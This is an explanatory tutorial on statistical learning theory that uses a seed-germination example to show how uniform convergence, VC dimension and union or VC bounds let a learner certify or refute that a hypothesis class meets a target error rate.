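# Certifying a near-optimal hypothesis from low training error under uniform convergence

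## Training error, true error and uniform convergence

Statistical learning theory is the mathematics of prediction from examples. A learner tries a set of candidate predictors on examples with known answers and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes. The central problem is how closely that predictor's error rate on the examples matches its error rate on new cases.

Suppose the best candidate errs on 7% of the training examples, and the job calls for a predictor that errs on at most 10% of new cases. The three-point margin may be ample evidence that the set of candidates contains such a predictor, or it may give no assurance at all. That depends mostly on how many examples the learner had and how flexible the set of candidates is.

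### The basic quantities

A seed bank wants to predict from a seed's moisture content whether it will germinate. The staff have measured the moisture of 10,000 seeds and planted them. The sample S consists of m = 10,000 pairs (x, y), one for each seed, where x is the moisture reading and y is 1 if the seed germinated and 0 if it failed. We assume the pairs are independent draws from one fixed, unknown probability distribution D. Because D is a distribution over pairs, two seeds with the same moisture can have different outcomes, so there may be no rule based on moisture alone that is always right.

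The staff suspect that seeds fail when they are too dry or too damp, so they consider only rules that predict germination if the moisture lies between a and b, and failure otherwise. Each choice of a and b is a hypothesis h. These hypotheses and the rule that always predicts failure form the hypothesis class H. A loss function scores a single prediction, and the one here is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a mistake. The remaining quantities are averages of the loss over D or over S, and their notation follows the textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), *Understanding Machine Learning*.

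| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Can the learner compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_D(h) | true risk | expected loss of h on a fresh example from D; here, the probability of a mistake | no, because D is unknown |
| L_S(h) | empirical risk, or training error | average loss of h on the sample S | yes |
| L* | best-in-class risk | lowest L_D(h) over all h in H | no |
| M | lowest training error | lowest L_S(h) over all h in H | yes, if the search over H is complete |
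| ĥ | empirical risk minimizer (ERM) | a hypothesis in H whose training error equals M | yes, on the same condition |

(In an infinite class there may be no hypothesis that attains the lowest true risk exactly. L* is then the greatest lower bound, and little changes.)

In the seed bank's data, the best interval misclassifies 700 seeds, so M = 0.07. The staff want to know whether L* ≤ τ, where τ = 0.10. They cannot compute L* exactly from the sample, but they can compute M, because an interval's training error depends only on which sampled readings fall inside it. With 10,000 distinct readings, there are 50,005,001 cases to check, which a computer can do quickly.

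### Why the lowest training error runs low

Suppose a fair coin determines the labels of ten examples, and the class holds 1,000 predictors that each guess at random. Because each new label is also a fair coin flip, every predictor has a true risk of exactly 0.5, so L* = 0.5.

Any given predictor matches all ten labels with probability 1/2^10, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that none of the 1,000 predictors does so is (1 − 1/1,024)^1,000, about 38%. So with a probability of about 62%, at least one predictor is perfect on the sample and M is zero, although that predictor is still wrong half the time on new data. Some predictor almost certainly makes at most one mistake on the ten examples. With 20 examples instead of ten, the chance that some predictor is perfect drops to about 0.1%.

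The same thing happens, to a lesser degree, with real data. For any fixed hypothesis h, the average of L_S(h) over samples drawn from D equals L_D(h). The lowest training error M is never larger than L_S(h), so its average is at most L_D(h) for every h in the class, and hence at most L*. The true risk L_D(ĥ) of the hypothesis that attains M is at least L*, because ĥ is in the class.

Training error can be far lower than true error. Sutherland (2024), in the course notes *CPSC 532D — Statistical Learning Theory*, fits polynomials of increasing degree to noisy points from a cubic curve, using the squared distance between prediction and truth as the loss. At degree 3, the average loss is 0.23 on the training points and 0.34 on test points. At degree 14, it is 0.00 on the training points and more than 778,000 on the test points.

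Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call a sample misleading if some hypothesis with a high true risk has zero training error on it. The misleading samples for any one bad hypothesis are usually a tiny share of all possible samples, but if a class has many bad hypotheses, their misleading samples together may make up most of the possible samples. In the coin example, each share is 1 in 1,024, and a thousand of them, with some overlap, make up 62%.

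### From one hypothesis to the whole class

By the law of large numbers, the training error of any one hypothesis fixed in advance converges to its true risk as the sample grows. If the staff had chosen a single interval before looking at the data, an error rate of 7% on 10,000 seeds would be a good estimate of its true risk, with a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point.

This reasoning fails for the ERM. The argument for a single hypothesis requires its losses on the separate examples to be independent. As Sutherland points out, the losses of ĥ are not, because the choice of ĥ depends on the whole sample. The law also describes only the limit, so it doesn't quantify the gap at any given sample size.

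If the seed bank can use any finite number of moisture windows instead of one, the staff can draw a window around the reading of each seed that germinated, narrow enough to exclude every seed that failed. This rule makes no mistakes on the sample, but it predicts failure for almost every new seed, because hardly any new readings fall inside the windows. If 80% of seeds germinate, its true risk is close to 80%. A larger sample does not help, because the staff can draw more and narrower windows. The law of large numbers holds for each individual rule in this class, yet at every sample size some rule has a gap of nearly 80 percentage points between its training error and its true risk.

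Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, posed the problem in terms of events. Bernoulli's theorem concerns the relative frequency of one event, but many applications need to estimate the probabilities of a whole class of events from the same sample. For a learner, the event is "h makes a mistake", its relative frequency is L_S(h) and its probability is L_D(h). The learner needs the largest gap between L_S(h) and L_D(h) over the class to shrink as the sample grows, and they noted that this can fail even in very simple examples.

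The modern definition puts numbers on the requirement. A class H has the uniform convergence property if there is a function m_H(ε, δ) such that, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1 and for every distribution D, a sample of at least m_H(ε, δ) independent examples from D satisfies the following with probability at least 1 − δ:

|L_S(h) − L_D(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H at the same time.

The order of the quantifiers matters. The function m_H depends on the class, ε and δ, but not on D, so a learner who knows nothing about D can still work out how many examples to collect. Because "for every h" is inside the probability, the guarantee covers all hypotheses at once. Knowing only that each h separately probably has a small gap is of little use for selection. In the coin example, each predictor has a 99.9% chance of not looking perfect, but the chance that none of the 1,000 looks perfect is 38%.

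The confidence parameter δ is a probability over draws of the sample, so it describes the procedure before anyone has seen the data. For fixed m and δ, the error margin is the smallest ε that the guarantee allows. When the guarantee holds, M lies within ε of L*, which is why it makes sense to compare M with a threshold. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, describes such a guarantee with Mikhail Belkin's phrase "what you see is what you get".

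### Shattering and the VC dimension

Whether a class has uniform convergence depends on how many ways it can label a given set of points. The class of single intervals and the class of finite unions of intervals both contain infinitely many hypotheses, but only the first has uniform convergence.

A class shatters a set of points if, for every assignment of 0s and 1s to those points, some hypothesis in the class produces it. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If the class shatters sets of every size, d is infinite.

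Single intervals are a simple example. If two seeds have moisture readings of 6% and 9%, an interval can contain both readings, only the first, only the second, or neither, which gives all four labellings. If a third seed reads 12%, one of the eight labellings is impossible, because any interval that contains 6% and 12% also contains 9%. The same is true for any three readings, so d = 2.

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues give this example and several others in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989). Unions of up to s intervals have VC dimension 2s, so a seed bank that allowed five windows would have d = 10, and one that allowed any finite number would have infinite d. Half-planes, the regions on one side of a straight line, have d = 3. They can't produce every labelling of three points in a row, but they can for the corners of a triangle, and one such set is enough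 to show that d is at least 3. In n dimensions, half-spaces have d = n + 1.

The number of adjustable parameters is a poor guide to the VC dimension. The rules that classify x by the sign of sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension, because for every n, some set of n points can be labelled in every possible way by varying α. The number of hypotheses gives only an upper limit. A class needs at least 2^d members to shatter d points, so a finite class H has VC dimension d ≤ log₂|H|. If the seed bank's meter showed only 100 different readings, there would be 5,051 distinct interval rules and this limit would be 12, although the VC dimension would still be 2.

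A finite d protects the learner because it limits how many labellings the class can produce on a large sample. On ten distinct readings, intervals can produce only 56 of the 1,024 possible labellings. If a coin flip had decided whether each of ten seeds germinated, the probability that some interval fit the outcomes perfectly would be 56/1,024, or about 5%. The probability for the 1,000 random guessers was 62%, even though the class of intervals is infinite.

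Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that this pattern is general. They defined the growth function as the largest number of labellings that a class can produce on r points. It either equals 2^r for every r or never exceeds r^n + 1, where n is the smallest r at which it is less than 2^r (n = d + 1 in the notation here). So if a class cannot shatter any set of a certain size, the fraction of labellings it can produce tends to zero as the sample grows.

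### Learnability

The concept of learnability came from computer science. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) called a class learnable if some algorithm, for any distribution of the examples, outputs an approximately correct program with high probability. Later writers named this "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. For binary classification with the 0–1 loss, finite VC dimension, uniform convergence and learnability are equivalent under a mild technical condition on the class.

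Finite d, uniform convergence and learnability all imply one another. If d is finite, the growth function is polynomial, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that this is enough for uniform convergence under any distribution. Uniform convergence makes the ERM a successful learner, since a hypothesis with the lowest error on a representative sample must have close to the lowest true error. Blumer and colleagues showed that a learnable class must have finite d. Suppose D is uniform over d points that the class shatters. The class contains every labeling of these points, so a learner who has seen m examples knows nothing about the labels of the unseen points. Averaged over the hypotheses that might be the true one, the error is at least (d − m)/(2d). If d is infinite, one can choose ten times as many shattered points as examples, and the average error is then at least 45%, however large the sample.

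The equivalence concerns the number of examples, not computing time. Valiant's definition also required a polynomial-time algorithm, which is a real restriction. Valiant argued that if secure ciphers exist, no efficient algorithm can learn the class of all functions computable by small circuits, even though for a fixed size that class is finite and so has a finite VC dimension. Reaching M itself, and not just some low training error, can also be computationally hard.

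### Two meanings of "near-optimal"

The original form of PAC learning assumes that some hypothesis in the class makes no mistakes, and it requires a true risk of at most ε. The agnostic form drops this assumption and requires only that L_D(ĥ) ≤ L* + ε, so the learner has to come close to the best hypothesis in the class, however bad that is. The two requirements are the same when L* = 0, but when L* is large, a hypothesis can meet the agnostic one and still have a high true risk. If the best interval for the seeds had a true risk of 30%, a learner who found one at 31% would have succeeded in the agnostic sense but would be no use to a seed bank that needs 10%. In the coin example, every predictor is optimal within its class but useless.

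The seed bank's question is of the absolute kind, with τ = 0.10 in place of zero. An agnostic guarantee cannot answer it alone, because it gives no information about the size of L*. Uniform convergence can, since it relates training errors directly to true risks. Sterkenburg (2026), in a sequel also titled *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, counts this as a separate justification for minimizing training error, as the learner will probably be able to tell if the class is bad. With ten examples, the 1,000 random guessers usually include one that makes no errors on the sample. With 10,000 examples, the best of them would err on about 48% of the sample, far above the 10% target.

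## The threshold rule and why it works

Uniform convergence keeps M within ε of L*, so if M differs from 10% by more than ε, the seed bank can tell whether some interval meets its 10% target.

### The rule and its proof

The test takes a hypothesis class H, a sample S of m examples, a threshold τ, a confidence parameter δ and an error margin ε. The margin must be one that uniform convergence guarantees for that class, sample size and δ. The learner finds M and compares it with two lines:

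- If M ≤ τ − ε, the class passes: some hypothesis in H has a true risk of at most τ.
- If M > τ + ε, the test refutes the class: every hypothesis in H has a true risk above τ.
- If M lies between the lines, the test is undecided.

To prove this, suppose the sample is a good one, meaning that |L_S(h) − L_D(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H. The rest is arithmetic. For a pass, start from the empirical risk minimizer ĥ:

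Because the sample is good, L_D(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + ε. Since ĥ attains the lowest training error, M, the right-hand side equals M + ε. This is at most τ because M ≤ τ − ε, so L_D(ĥ) ≤ τ.

This gives the learner more than the existence of a good hypothesis, since ĥ itself meets the target. For a refutation, take any h in H:

If M > τ + ε, then L_D(h) > τ. Because the sample is good, L_D(h) ≥ L_S(h) − ε. No training error is below M, so L_S(h) − ε ≥ M − ε, which is greater than τ.

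Before its last line, each argument proves one of the two inequalities in M − ε ≤ L* ≤ M + ε. The test is undecided exactly when τ lies in this range, because L* could then be on either side of τ. These bounds can fail only if the sample is not good, which happens with probability at most δ.

Without the margin, a learner would accept the class whenever M ≤ τ, and the first two lines of the proof would give only L_D(ĥ) ≤ τ + ε. With ε = 0.03 and 900 mistakes on 10,000 seeds, for instance, the staff could conclude only that their interval errs on at most 12% of new seeds, which is above the 10% target. This rule can also approve a class that misses the target. Suppose the best interval errs on 10.1% of new seeds. That interval makes 1,000 mistakes or fewer in more than a third of samples of 10,000, and M is at most that interval's training error, so the learner would wrongly approve the class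 in more than a third of samples.

### How close the chosen hypothesis is to the best one

On a good sample, ĥ is also close to the best hypothesis in the class, whatever τ is. For any h in H,

L_D(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + ε ≤ L_S(h) + ε ≤ L_D(h) + 2ε.

The middle step holds because ĥ has the lowest training error. The chain holds for every h, so L_D(ĥ) ≤ L* + 2ε. The margin appears twice because ĥ's training error can be up to ε below its true error, while the best hypothesis's training error can be up to ε above its true error.

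Hajek and Raginsky (2019), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, call the general fact the mismatched minimization lemma. If an approximation is within ε of a function G everywhere, then at any point that minimizes the approximation, G is within 2ε of its lowest value.

The learner can compute the bound L_D(ĥ) ≤ M + ε because M and ε are known, but typically can't compute L_D(ĥ) ≤ L* + 2ε because it depends on L*. With ε = 0.03, the L* bound guarantees that the error of the seed bank's interval is within six percentage points of the best interval's, but the staff can compare only the M bound with their 10% target.

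### Refutation depends on a single hypothesis

The proof above used the whole-class margin in both directions, but a refutation can do with much less. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. For one hypothesis fixed before the sample is drawn, and a loss between 0 and 1, the inequality implies that the training error exceeds the true risk by more than

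t = √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

with probability at most δ.

Let h* be a hypothesis in H whose true risk equals L*. Nobody knows which one it is, but it depends only on the class and the distribution, so the sample has no influence on it and Hoeffding's inequality applies. With probability at least 1 − δ,

M ≤ L_S(h*) ≤ L* + t, and therefore L* ≥ M − t.

So the learner can refute the class as soon as M > τ + t. *Understanding Machine Learning* uses the same argument to diagnose failed learning, attributing the failure to the class when the ERM has a large training error.

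The bound does not depend on the size or VC dimension of the class. It holds even for the class of rules with any finite number of moisture windows, but it is useless there because M is zero on any sample with distinct readings, which gives only L* ≥ −t. A very rich class is no more likely to be falsely refuted than a small one, but it may be impossible to refute.

The bound also holds in an infinite class with no best hypothesis. For any u > 0, the class contains a fixed hypothesis with true risk at most L* + u, so M exceeds L* + u + t with probability at most δ. As u shrinks to zero, these events increase to the event that M exceeds L* + t, which therefore also has probability at most δ.

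Under the 0–1 loss, some hypothesis always attains the lowest training error M, because training error on m examples can take only the finitely many values 0, 1/m, 2/m, ..., 1. Under other losses, there may be no hypothesis that attains the infimum, so the learner may have to settle for one whose training error is within u of it. The 2ε guarantee then becomes 2ε + u.

This shortcut doesn't work for a pass, because ĥ depends on the sample and the bound must then cover the whole class. However, Sutherland notes that the argument uses only one direction of the bound, namely that no hypothesis's true risk exceeds its training error by more than ε.

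The learner can also avoid this problem by collecting a second sample. The new examples played no part in choosing ĥ, so ĥ counts as fixed with respect to them, and its error rate on them understates its true error by more than the margin with probability at most δ. For the seed bank, planting and testing 10,000 more seeds from the chosen interval would reduce the margin from three points to about 1.2.

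Controlling the class makes M trustworthy but does not make M low. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) illustrate this in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* with functions from {0, …, 18} to itself, using arithmetic modulo 19. One class contains the 361 functions of the form ax + b, and the other contains the 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. The classes are the same size, so a margin based on size alone is the same for both.

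Let the true function be f(x) = x. The first class contains f, so its L* is 0. A member of the second class can agree with f on at most three of the 19 inputs, because a cubic equation modulo a prime has at most three solutions. If all inputs are equally likely, L* for the second class is 16/19, or about 84%. Yet both classes contain a perfect fit on the three inputs 4, 8 and 11. With a large sample, the first class would pass a 10% test and the second would fail it, but we could not tell which would pass without the data.

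### The seed bank's numbers

The seed bank has τ = 0.10, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Suppose the error margin for its class at this m and δ is ε = 0.03. The allowance for a single hypothesis is t = √(ln 20 / 20,000), or about 0.0122. The pass line is τ − ε = 0.07, and the refutation line drops from τ + ε = 0.13 to τ + t, or about 0.112.

| Mistakes by the best interval on 10,000 seeds | M | Outcome | Conclusion |
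|---|---|---|---|
| 700 or fewer | at most 0.07 | pass | L* ≤ 0.10, and ĥ meets the target |
| 701 to 1,122 | between the lines | undecided | L* may be on either side of 0.10 |
| 1,123 or more | above 0.1122 | refutation | every interval errs on more than 10% of new seeds |

The best interval made 700 mistakes, the most allowed for the class to pass. With 701, the staff would not have had an answer.

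The rule now relies on two probabilistic statements, one for the pass line and one for the refutation line, and each can fail with probability 0.05. The chance of a wrong verdict is still at most 0.05, so there is no need to reduce each side to 0.025. The true L* is a fixed number, and only one kind of mistake is possible for it: a false refutation if L* is at most 0.10, or a false pass if it is above 0.10. Either mistake has probability at most 0.05, so the bound holds even though the staff don't know which case they are in.

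Splitting matters if the staff want to report a range, because the claim that L* lies between M − t and M + ε can fail at either end, and the two failure probabilities add up to 0.10.

### Decisions with a gap

An undecided result is awkward if the staff have to act on it. They can avoid one by accepting some slack. They then only need to distinguish a class with L* ≤ τ from one with L* ≥ τ + γ, and either answer is acceptable in between. The gap γ is the amount by which a class must miss the target before the miss matters.

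On a good sample, a class with L* ≤ τ has M ≤ τ + ε, and a class with L* ≥ τ + γ has M ≥ τ + γ − ε. These ranges don't overlap if ε is less than γ/2, so a cutoff at τ + γ/2 separates the two cases. With ε = 0.03, for example, a cutoff can separate a class with L* = 10% from one with L* just over 16%.

The allowance t improves on this because the first of the two statements concerns only the best hypothesis. A class with L* ≤ 0.10 has M ≤ 0.1122 with probability at least 95%, and one with L* ≥ 0.143 has M ≥ 0.113 with the same probability. A cutoff of 0.1122 can therefore tell the two cases apart. In general, the gap between the two values of L* has to exceed ε + t instead of 2ε. Because ε and t both shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√m, halving the gap takes about four times as many examples.

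Because there are only two answers, a "yes" is a weaker conclusion than a pass. If M = 0.11, the staff answer "yes" but have shown only that L* is at most 0.14.

The staff can use the same arithmetic to work out in advance when the three-outcome test is likely to be decisive. If the best interval errs on 5.7% of new seeds or fewer, the class passes with probability at least 95%, and if it errs on 14.3% or more, the test refutes the class with probability at least 95%. Between those figures, the staff have no such assurance of a verdict.

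### Near-optimal among all predictors

Passing the threshold test shows how the class compares with a target, and the 2ε guarantee shows how ĥ compares with the rest of its class. Neither shows how ĥ compares with predictors outside the class. For that, the learner needs to know the lowest error any predictor could achieve.

If D were known, the best rule based on moisture would be to predict germination at a given reading if at least half of the seeds with that reading germinate. Its true risk, the Bayes rate, is the lowest that any predictor using only moisture can achieve. If the staff know that the Bayes rate is at least b, then a pass shows that the true risk of ĥ is within τ − b of that of the best such predictor, even if that predictor is outside the class.

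Label noise of a known rate gives such a floor. Suppose moisture determines germination exactly, but a clerk records the wrong outcome for 6% of the seeds, at random and regardless of moisture. Hajek and Raginsky show that if noise flips each label with probability η, below one half, a rule's true risk is η + (1 − 2η)p, where p is the probability that the rule disagrees with the noise-free label. With η = 0.06, no rule can have a true risk below 6% against the clerk's records. A pass at τ = 0.10 puts ĥ within four percentage points of that floor. It also gives p ≤ 0.04/0.88, or about 4.5%, so the certified rule predicts actual germination correctly more than 95% of the time.

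When the noise rate is unknown, a pass at 10% shows only that ĥ's error is within ten percentage points of the best possible rule's, because that rule's error could be zero. A refutation is also ambiguous. *Understanding Machine Learning* points out that L* always includes the Bayes rate, so a class might miss the target because intervals are the wrong shape or because moisture is too weak a predictor of germination. A richer class would help only in the first case. Sutherland adds that there is usually no clear way to estimate the Bayes rate from data.

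There is an exception when inputs repeat. If the moisture meter showed only 100 different readings, some seeds with the same reading would have different outcomes. Every possible rule would then make mistakes on the sample, and the rule with the lowest training error would predict the majority outcome at each reading. Suppose that rule gets 600 seeds wrong. The refutation bound holds for any class, including the class of all possible rules, so with 95% confidence no rule based on the meter's reading has a true risk below 0.06 − 0.0122, or about 4.8%. Together with the pass, this would put ĥ within about 5.2 points of the best possible rule. That conclusion requires both statements to hold, so its confidence is 90%.

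### When the learner cannot find the minimum

The seed bank could check every interval, so it knows M exactly. With a richer class, a learner usually finds a hypothesis h′ that may not have the lowest training error.

This does not invalidate a pass. The margin covers every hypothesis in the class, so L_D(h′) ≤ L_S(h′) + ε however the learner found h′. If an unfinished search finds an interval with 690 mistakes, the staff can stop searching.

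A high training error L_S(h′) does not by itself refute the class, because L_S(h′) is only an upper bound on M. If h′ has a training error of 20%, the class may be poor, or the search may have missed a much better hypothesis. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives two everyday reasons for a miss: a bug in the code, and a minimization problem so hard that the algorithm resorts to a heuristic. To refute the class, the learner needs either M itself or a proven lower bound B on M. The class is refuted if B > τ + t.

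Such proofs can require a lot of computation even for simple classes such as halfspaces. Halfspaces can split a finite sample in only finitely many ways, so an exhaustive search is possible. He and Little (2023), in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*, give a provably exact method whose running time grows like N^(D+1) for N points with D features. For 150 points and three features, they put the worst case at 1.2 seconds, compared with about 317 years for an earlier exact method. But 10,000 points with ten features would take on the order of 10⁴⁴ steps. Practitioners normally minimize a smoother substitute for the 0–1 loss, which does not guarantee reaching M.

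No algorithm is likely to remove this obstacle in general, because finding the best halfspace for noisy data is NP-hard. A fast method for it would give fast methods for a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have none. Even a rough answer is hard to compute. In *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds*, Bhattacharyya, Ghoshal and Saket (2017) proved that it is NP-hard to tell a sample on which some halfspace is right at least 99% of the time (M ≤ 0.01) from one on which no halfspace is right more than 51% of the time (M ≥ 0.49). The result also holds with any smaller positive constant in place of 0.01.

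A hypothesis that passes may also exist but be computationally hard to find. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proves that it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that does noticeably better than a coin flip on samples that a simple "and" of a few yes-or-no features labels almost perfectly. A halfspace can express any such rule, so M is close to zero on these samples.

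The two verdicts also differ in how easily they can be checked. Once somebody has found a good halfspace, anyone can check it quickly by counting its mistakes. Refutations probably don't always have such evidence, because if every sample with M ≥ 0.49 had a short, easily checked proof that M is above 0.01, then NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. So a learner who can't refute a class of halfspaces may be trying to prove a true statement that has no short proof.

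These results concern worst-case samples, whereas a test uses samples drawn from a distribution. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) notes that nobody has a clear way to extend NP-hardness to that setting. For well-behaved distributions, there are efficient algorithms with weaker guarantees, but cryptography provides evidence of hardness here too. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) derives hardness for halfspaces through the origin with Gaussian inputs from Learning With Errors, a problem widely believed to be intractable. A fast method for finding the ERM would conflict with such a result, because the ERM on a large enough sample is an agnostic learner.

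Proven lower bounds are more practical for small decision trees, which classify an example by a short series of questions about its features. Standard software picks the questions greedily, one at a time, so the tree may be far from the best. Hu, Chen and Allen (2026), in *Recursive Pricing and Incumbent Subtree Column Generation for Solving Optimal Classification Trees*, developed an exact search that can certify a tree as optimal. On some of their 27 benchmark datasets, it did so faster than general-purpose solvers.

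Their certificate gives no lower bound on M for the full class of trees, so it can't refute that class. To save time, the search considers only some cut-off values for each feature, and Hu and colleagues show that this can exclude the optimal tree. The cut-offs also depend on the sample, so the best tree that uses them isn't fixed in advance, and even refuting this smaller class would need the margin ε in place of t.

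The method in *An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees* (2026) maintains proven lower and upper bounds on the cost of the best tree and refines them until they meet. If the cost is simply the training error, a learner can stop the search before then. The class passes as soon as the method finds a tree with training error at most τ − ε, and it is refuted as soon as the lower bound rises above τ + t.

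## Computing the error margin for a given class

The margin of 0.03 in the seed bank's test was assumed. To run the test, the staff have to calculate ε from the class, the sample size and δ. Every method below gives a valid test, but the margins they give on the same data can differ by a factor of ten or more. If the margin is larger than τ, the test cannot be passed, even if some rule in the class makes no mistakes on the sample.

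### Finite classes

By Hoeffding's inequality, the gap for one hypothesis chosen in advance exceeds ε, in either direction, with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). To cover a whole class, the learner can add these probabilities, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound). This holds however the events depend on each other, which matters here because all the training errors come from the same sample.

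With |H| hypotheses, the chance that any of them has a gap above ε is therefore at most 2|H|e^(−2mε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2m) ).

If the seed bank's meter can show 1,413 readings, there are 998,992 distinct interval rules. Rounding up to a million and taking m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 gives ε = √(17.504/20,000) = 0.0296, which is where the 0.03 came from. If the meter is finer, the staff can allow only intervals that start and end on a grid of 1,413 values, as long as they fix the grid before they see which seeds germinated.

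The margin depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. Squaring the class size from a million to 10¹² rules raises the margin to 0.0396. A pass requires only one direction of the bound, so the learner can drop the 2 inside the logarithm, which lowers the margin for a million rules to 0.0290.

Solved for the sample size, the formula becomes

m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²).

Hajek and Raginsky derive the case of a single hypothesis from the number of tosses needed to estimate the bias of a coin. A margin of 0.03 at 95% confidence takes 2,050 tosses. With a million hypotheses, the same margin and confidence take 9,725 examples, less than five times as many. Shrinking the margin raises the sample size much more than enlarging the class does. For the same million hypotheses, a margin of 0.01 takes 87,522 examples.

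Any class that a computer can store is finite, so in principle this formula always applies. Sutherland applies it to a 100-megabyte neural network, which is 800 million bits, so there are 2^800,000,000 possible networks. The formula then requires about 28 billion examples to guarantee, with probability one half, that the ERM's error is within 20 percentage points of the best network's.

The learner can give some hypotheses a larger share of δ than others. Suppose the staff expect, before they see any data, that the best window starts and ends at whole percentages. About 120 windows on their grid do. If they give half of δ to these and half to the rest, the one-sided margin is 0.0206 for a whole-percentage window and 0.0296 for any other. This weighted version is the Occam's razor bound, and Langford (2005) proved that nobody can improve on it without extra information.

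Many of the seed bank's rules are nearly the same. If the readings are spread evenly, moving one end of a window by one grid step changes the prediction for only about seven of the 10,000 seeds, yet the union bound counts the new window as if it were unrelated to the old one. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) notes that the richness of the set matters rather than the number of rules, because similar rules tend to get low training error by chance on the same samples.

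### Counting labellings

Two windows that give the same prediction for every seed in the sample have the same training error. This suggests counting the distinct labellings of the sample instead of the windows, which also works for infinite classes. We write Π(r) for the growth function, the largest number of labellings the class can produce on r points.

Sauer's lemma bounds it in terms of the VC dimension d:

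Π(r) ≤ C(r,0) + C(r,1) + … + C(r,d) ≤ (er/d)^d for r ≥ d,

where C(r,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of r. Single intervals, with d = 2, reach the first bound exactly. On ten readings it gives 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, the number of labellings found earlier.

Sutherland derives the lemma from the fact that, on any finite set of points, a class produces at most as many labellings as there are subsets it shatters, counting the empty set. A class of VC dimension d shatters no subset with more than d points, so the lemma follows by counting the subsets with at most d points.

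We prove that fact by induction on the number of labellings. If there is only one, the empty set accounts for it. Otherwise some point x gets both labels, and we split the class into the hypotheses that label x with 1 and those that label it with 0. Each part produces fewer labellings than the whole class, so the fact holds for each part. Adding the two counts of shattered subsets counts a subset T twice only if both parts shatter it. In that case, the whole class also shatters T together with x. Neither part shatters this larger subset, since each gives x only one label, so it makes up for the second count of T.

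The learner still can't put Π(m) directly into the union bound, because two windows that agree on every sampled seed can have different true risks if they disagree on seeds outside the sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by using a second sample of m examples that exists only in the proof, a technique now called symmetrization. Georgia Tech's *A second look at the theory of generalization* gives the argument in three steps.

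1. Suppose some hypothesis has a gap above ε between its training error and its true risk. Its error on the imaginary sample is within ε/2 of its true risk at least half the time (unless m is so small that the final bound is useless anyway). So the probability of such a gap is at most twice the probability that some hypothesis has error rates on the two samples that differ by more than ε/2. The true risk has dropped out, and only 2m points matter.
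2. Because the two samples come from the same distribution, we can fix the 2m points and imagine splitting them in half at random. On these points the class has at most Π(2m) labellings, and the union bound over them costs a factor of Π(2m).
3. For one labelling, the mistakes are now fixed, and the only question is how unevenly a random split divides them. A version of Hoeffding's inequality for draws without replacement shows that the two error rates differ by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/8).

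Multiplying the three factors gives the VC bound. The probability that any hypothesis in the class has a gap above ε is at most

4 Π(2m) e^(−mε²/8),

and so the margin is ε = √( (8/m) · (ln Π(2m) + ln(4/δ)) ).

Suppose the seed bank allows up to five moisture windows, which makes d = 10. Sauer's lemma gives ln Π(20,000) ≤ 86.0, and with δ = 0.05 the margin is about 0.27, so no result on 10,000 seeds could meet a 10% target with this class. With a million seeds the margin is 0.033. The sample-size formula now has m on both sides, because Π depends on m, but repeated substitution converges quickly and gives about 1.23 million seeds for a margin of 0.03.

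Much of this is due to the proof. The exponent in the VC bound contains mε²/8, where the finite bound has 2mε², so the VC margin is four times as wide for the same count. For single intervals, where Π(20,000) is 200,010,001, the margin is 0.137.

Treating an infinite class as a finite one can therefore give a smaller margin. If a computer stores each of the ten window ends as a 32-bit number, there are at most 2³²⁰ five-window rules, and the union bound gives a margin of 0.106. If the ends lie on the fixed grid of 1,413 values, there are about 9 × 10²⁴ rules and the margin is 0.055. *Computable Shell Decomposition Bounds* (Langford and McAllester, 2004) makes the same comparison for a class with VC dimension 10 and 1,000 examples, and the finite count gives the tighter bound when the parameters are stored in few bits.

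### What chaining improves

The VC margin is of order √(d·ln(m/d)/m). Chaining, a more careful argument, removes the logarithm and gives √(d/m), the best possible order for a margin that must hold for every distribution.

The union bound counts a separate chance of failure for each labelling, even when two labellings differ on only one seed out of 10,000. Chaining first applies the union bound to a small set of labellings, chosen so that every other labelling is close to one in the set. It then adds successively finer sets, and at each stage bounds only the difference between a labelling and its nearest neighbour in the coarser set. These differences involve few seeds, so they fluctuate little, and the total over all stages stays proportional to √(d/m).

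This is a clear gain for theorems about rates, but a certificate needs actual numbers, and chaining proofs tend to have large constants. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, tracked the constant in one standard version. Translated to the 0–1 loss, their result bounds the average size of the largest gap by 60√(d/m). With d = 10, this bound is 1.9 at m = 10,000, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1. At m = 1,000,000 it is 0.19, almost six times the VC margin. It becomes smaller than the VC margin only at around 10¹⁹⁵ examples. A sharper chaining proof would lower that number, but the bound with the logarithm is the better choice for now.

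### Measuring the margin with random labels

The VC margin depends on the class only through d, so it must hold for the worst-case arrangement of the data. A learner can often get a smaller margin by measuring how flexible the class is on the actual sample.

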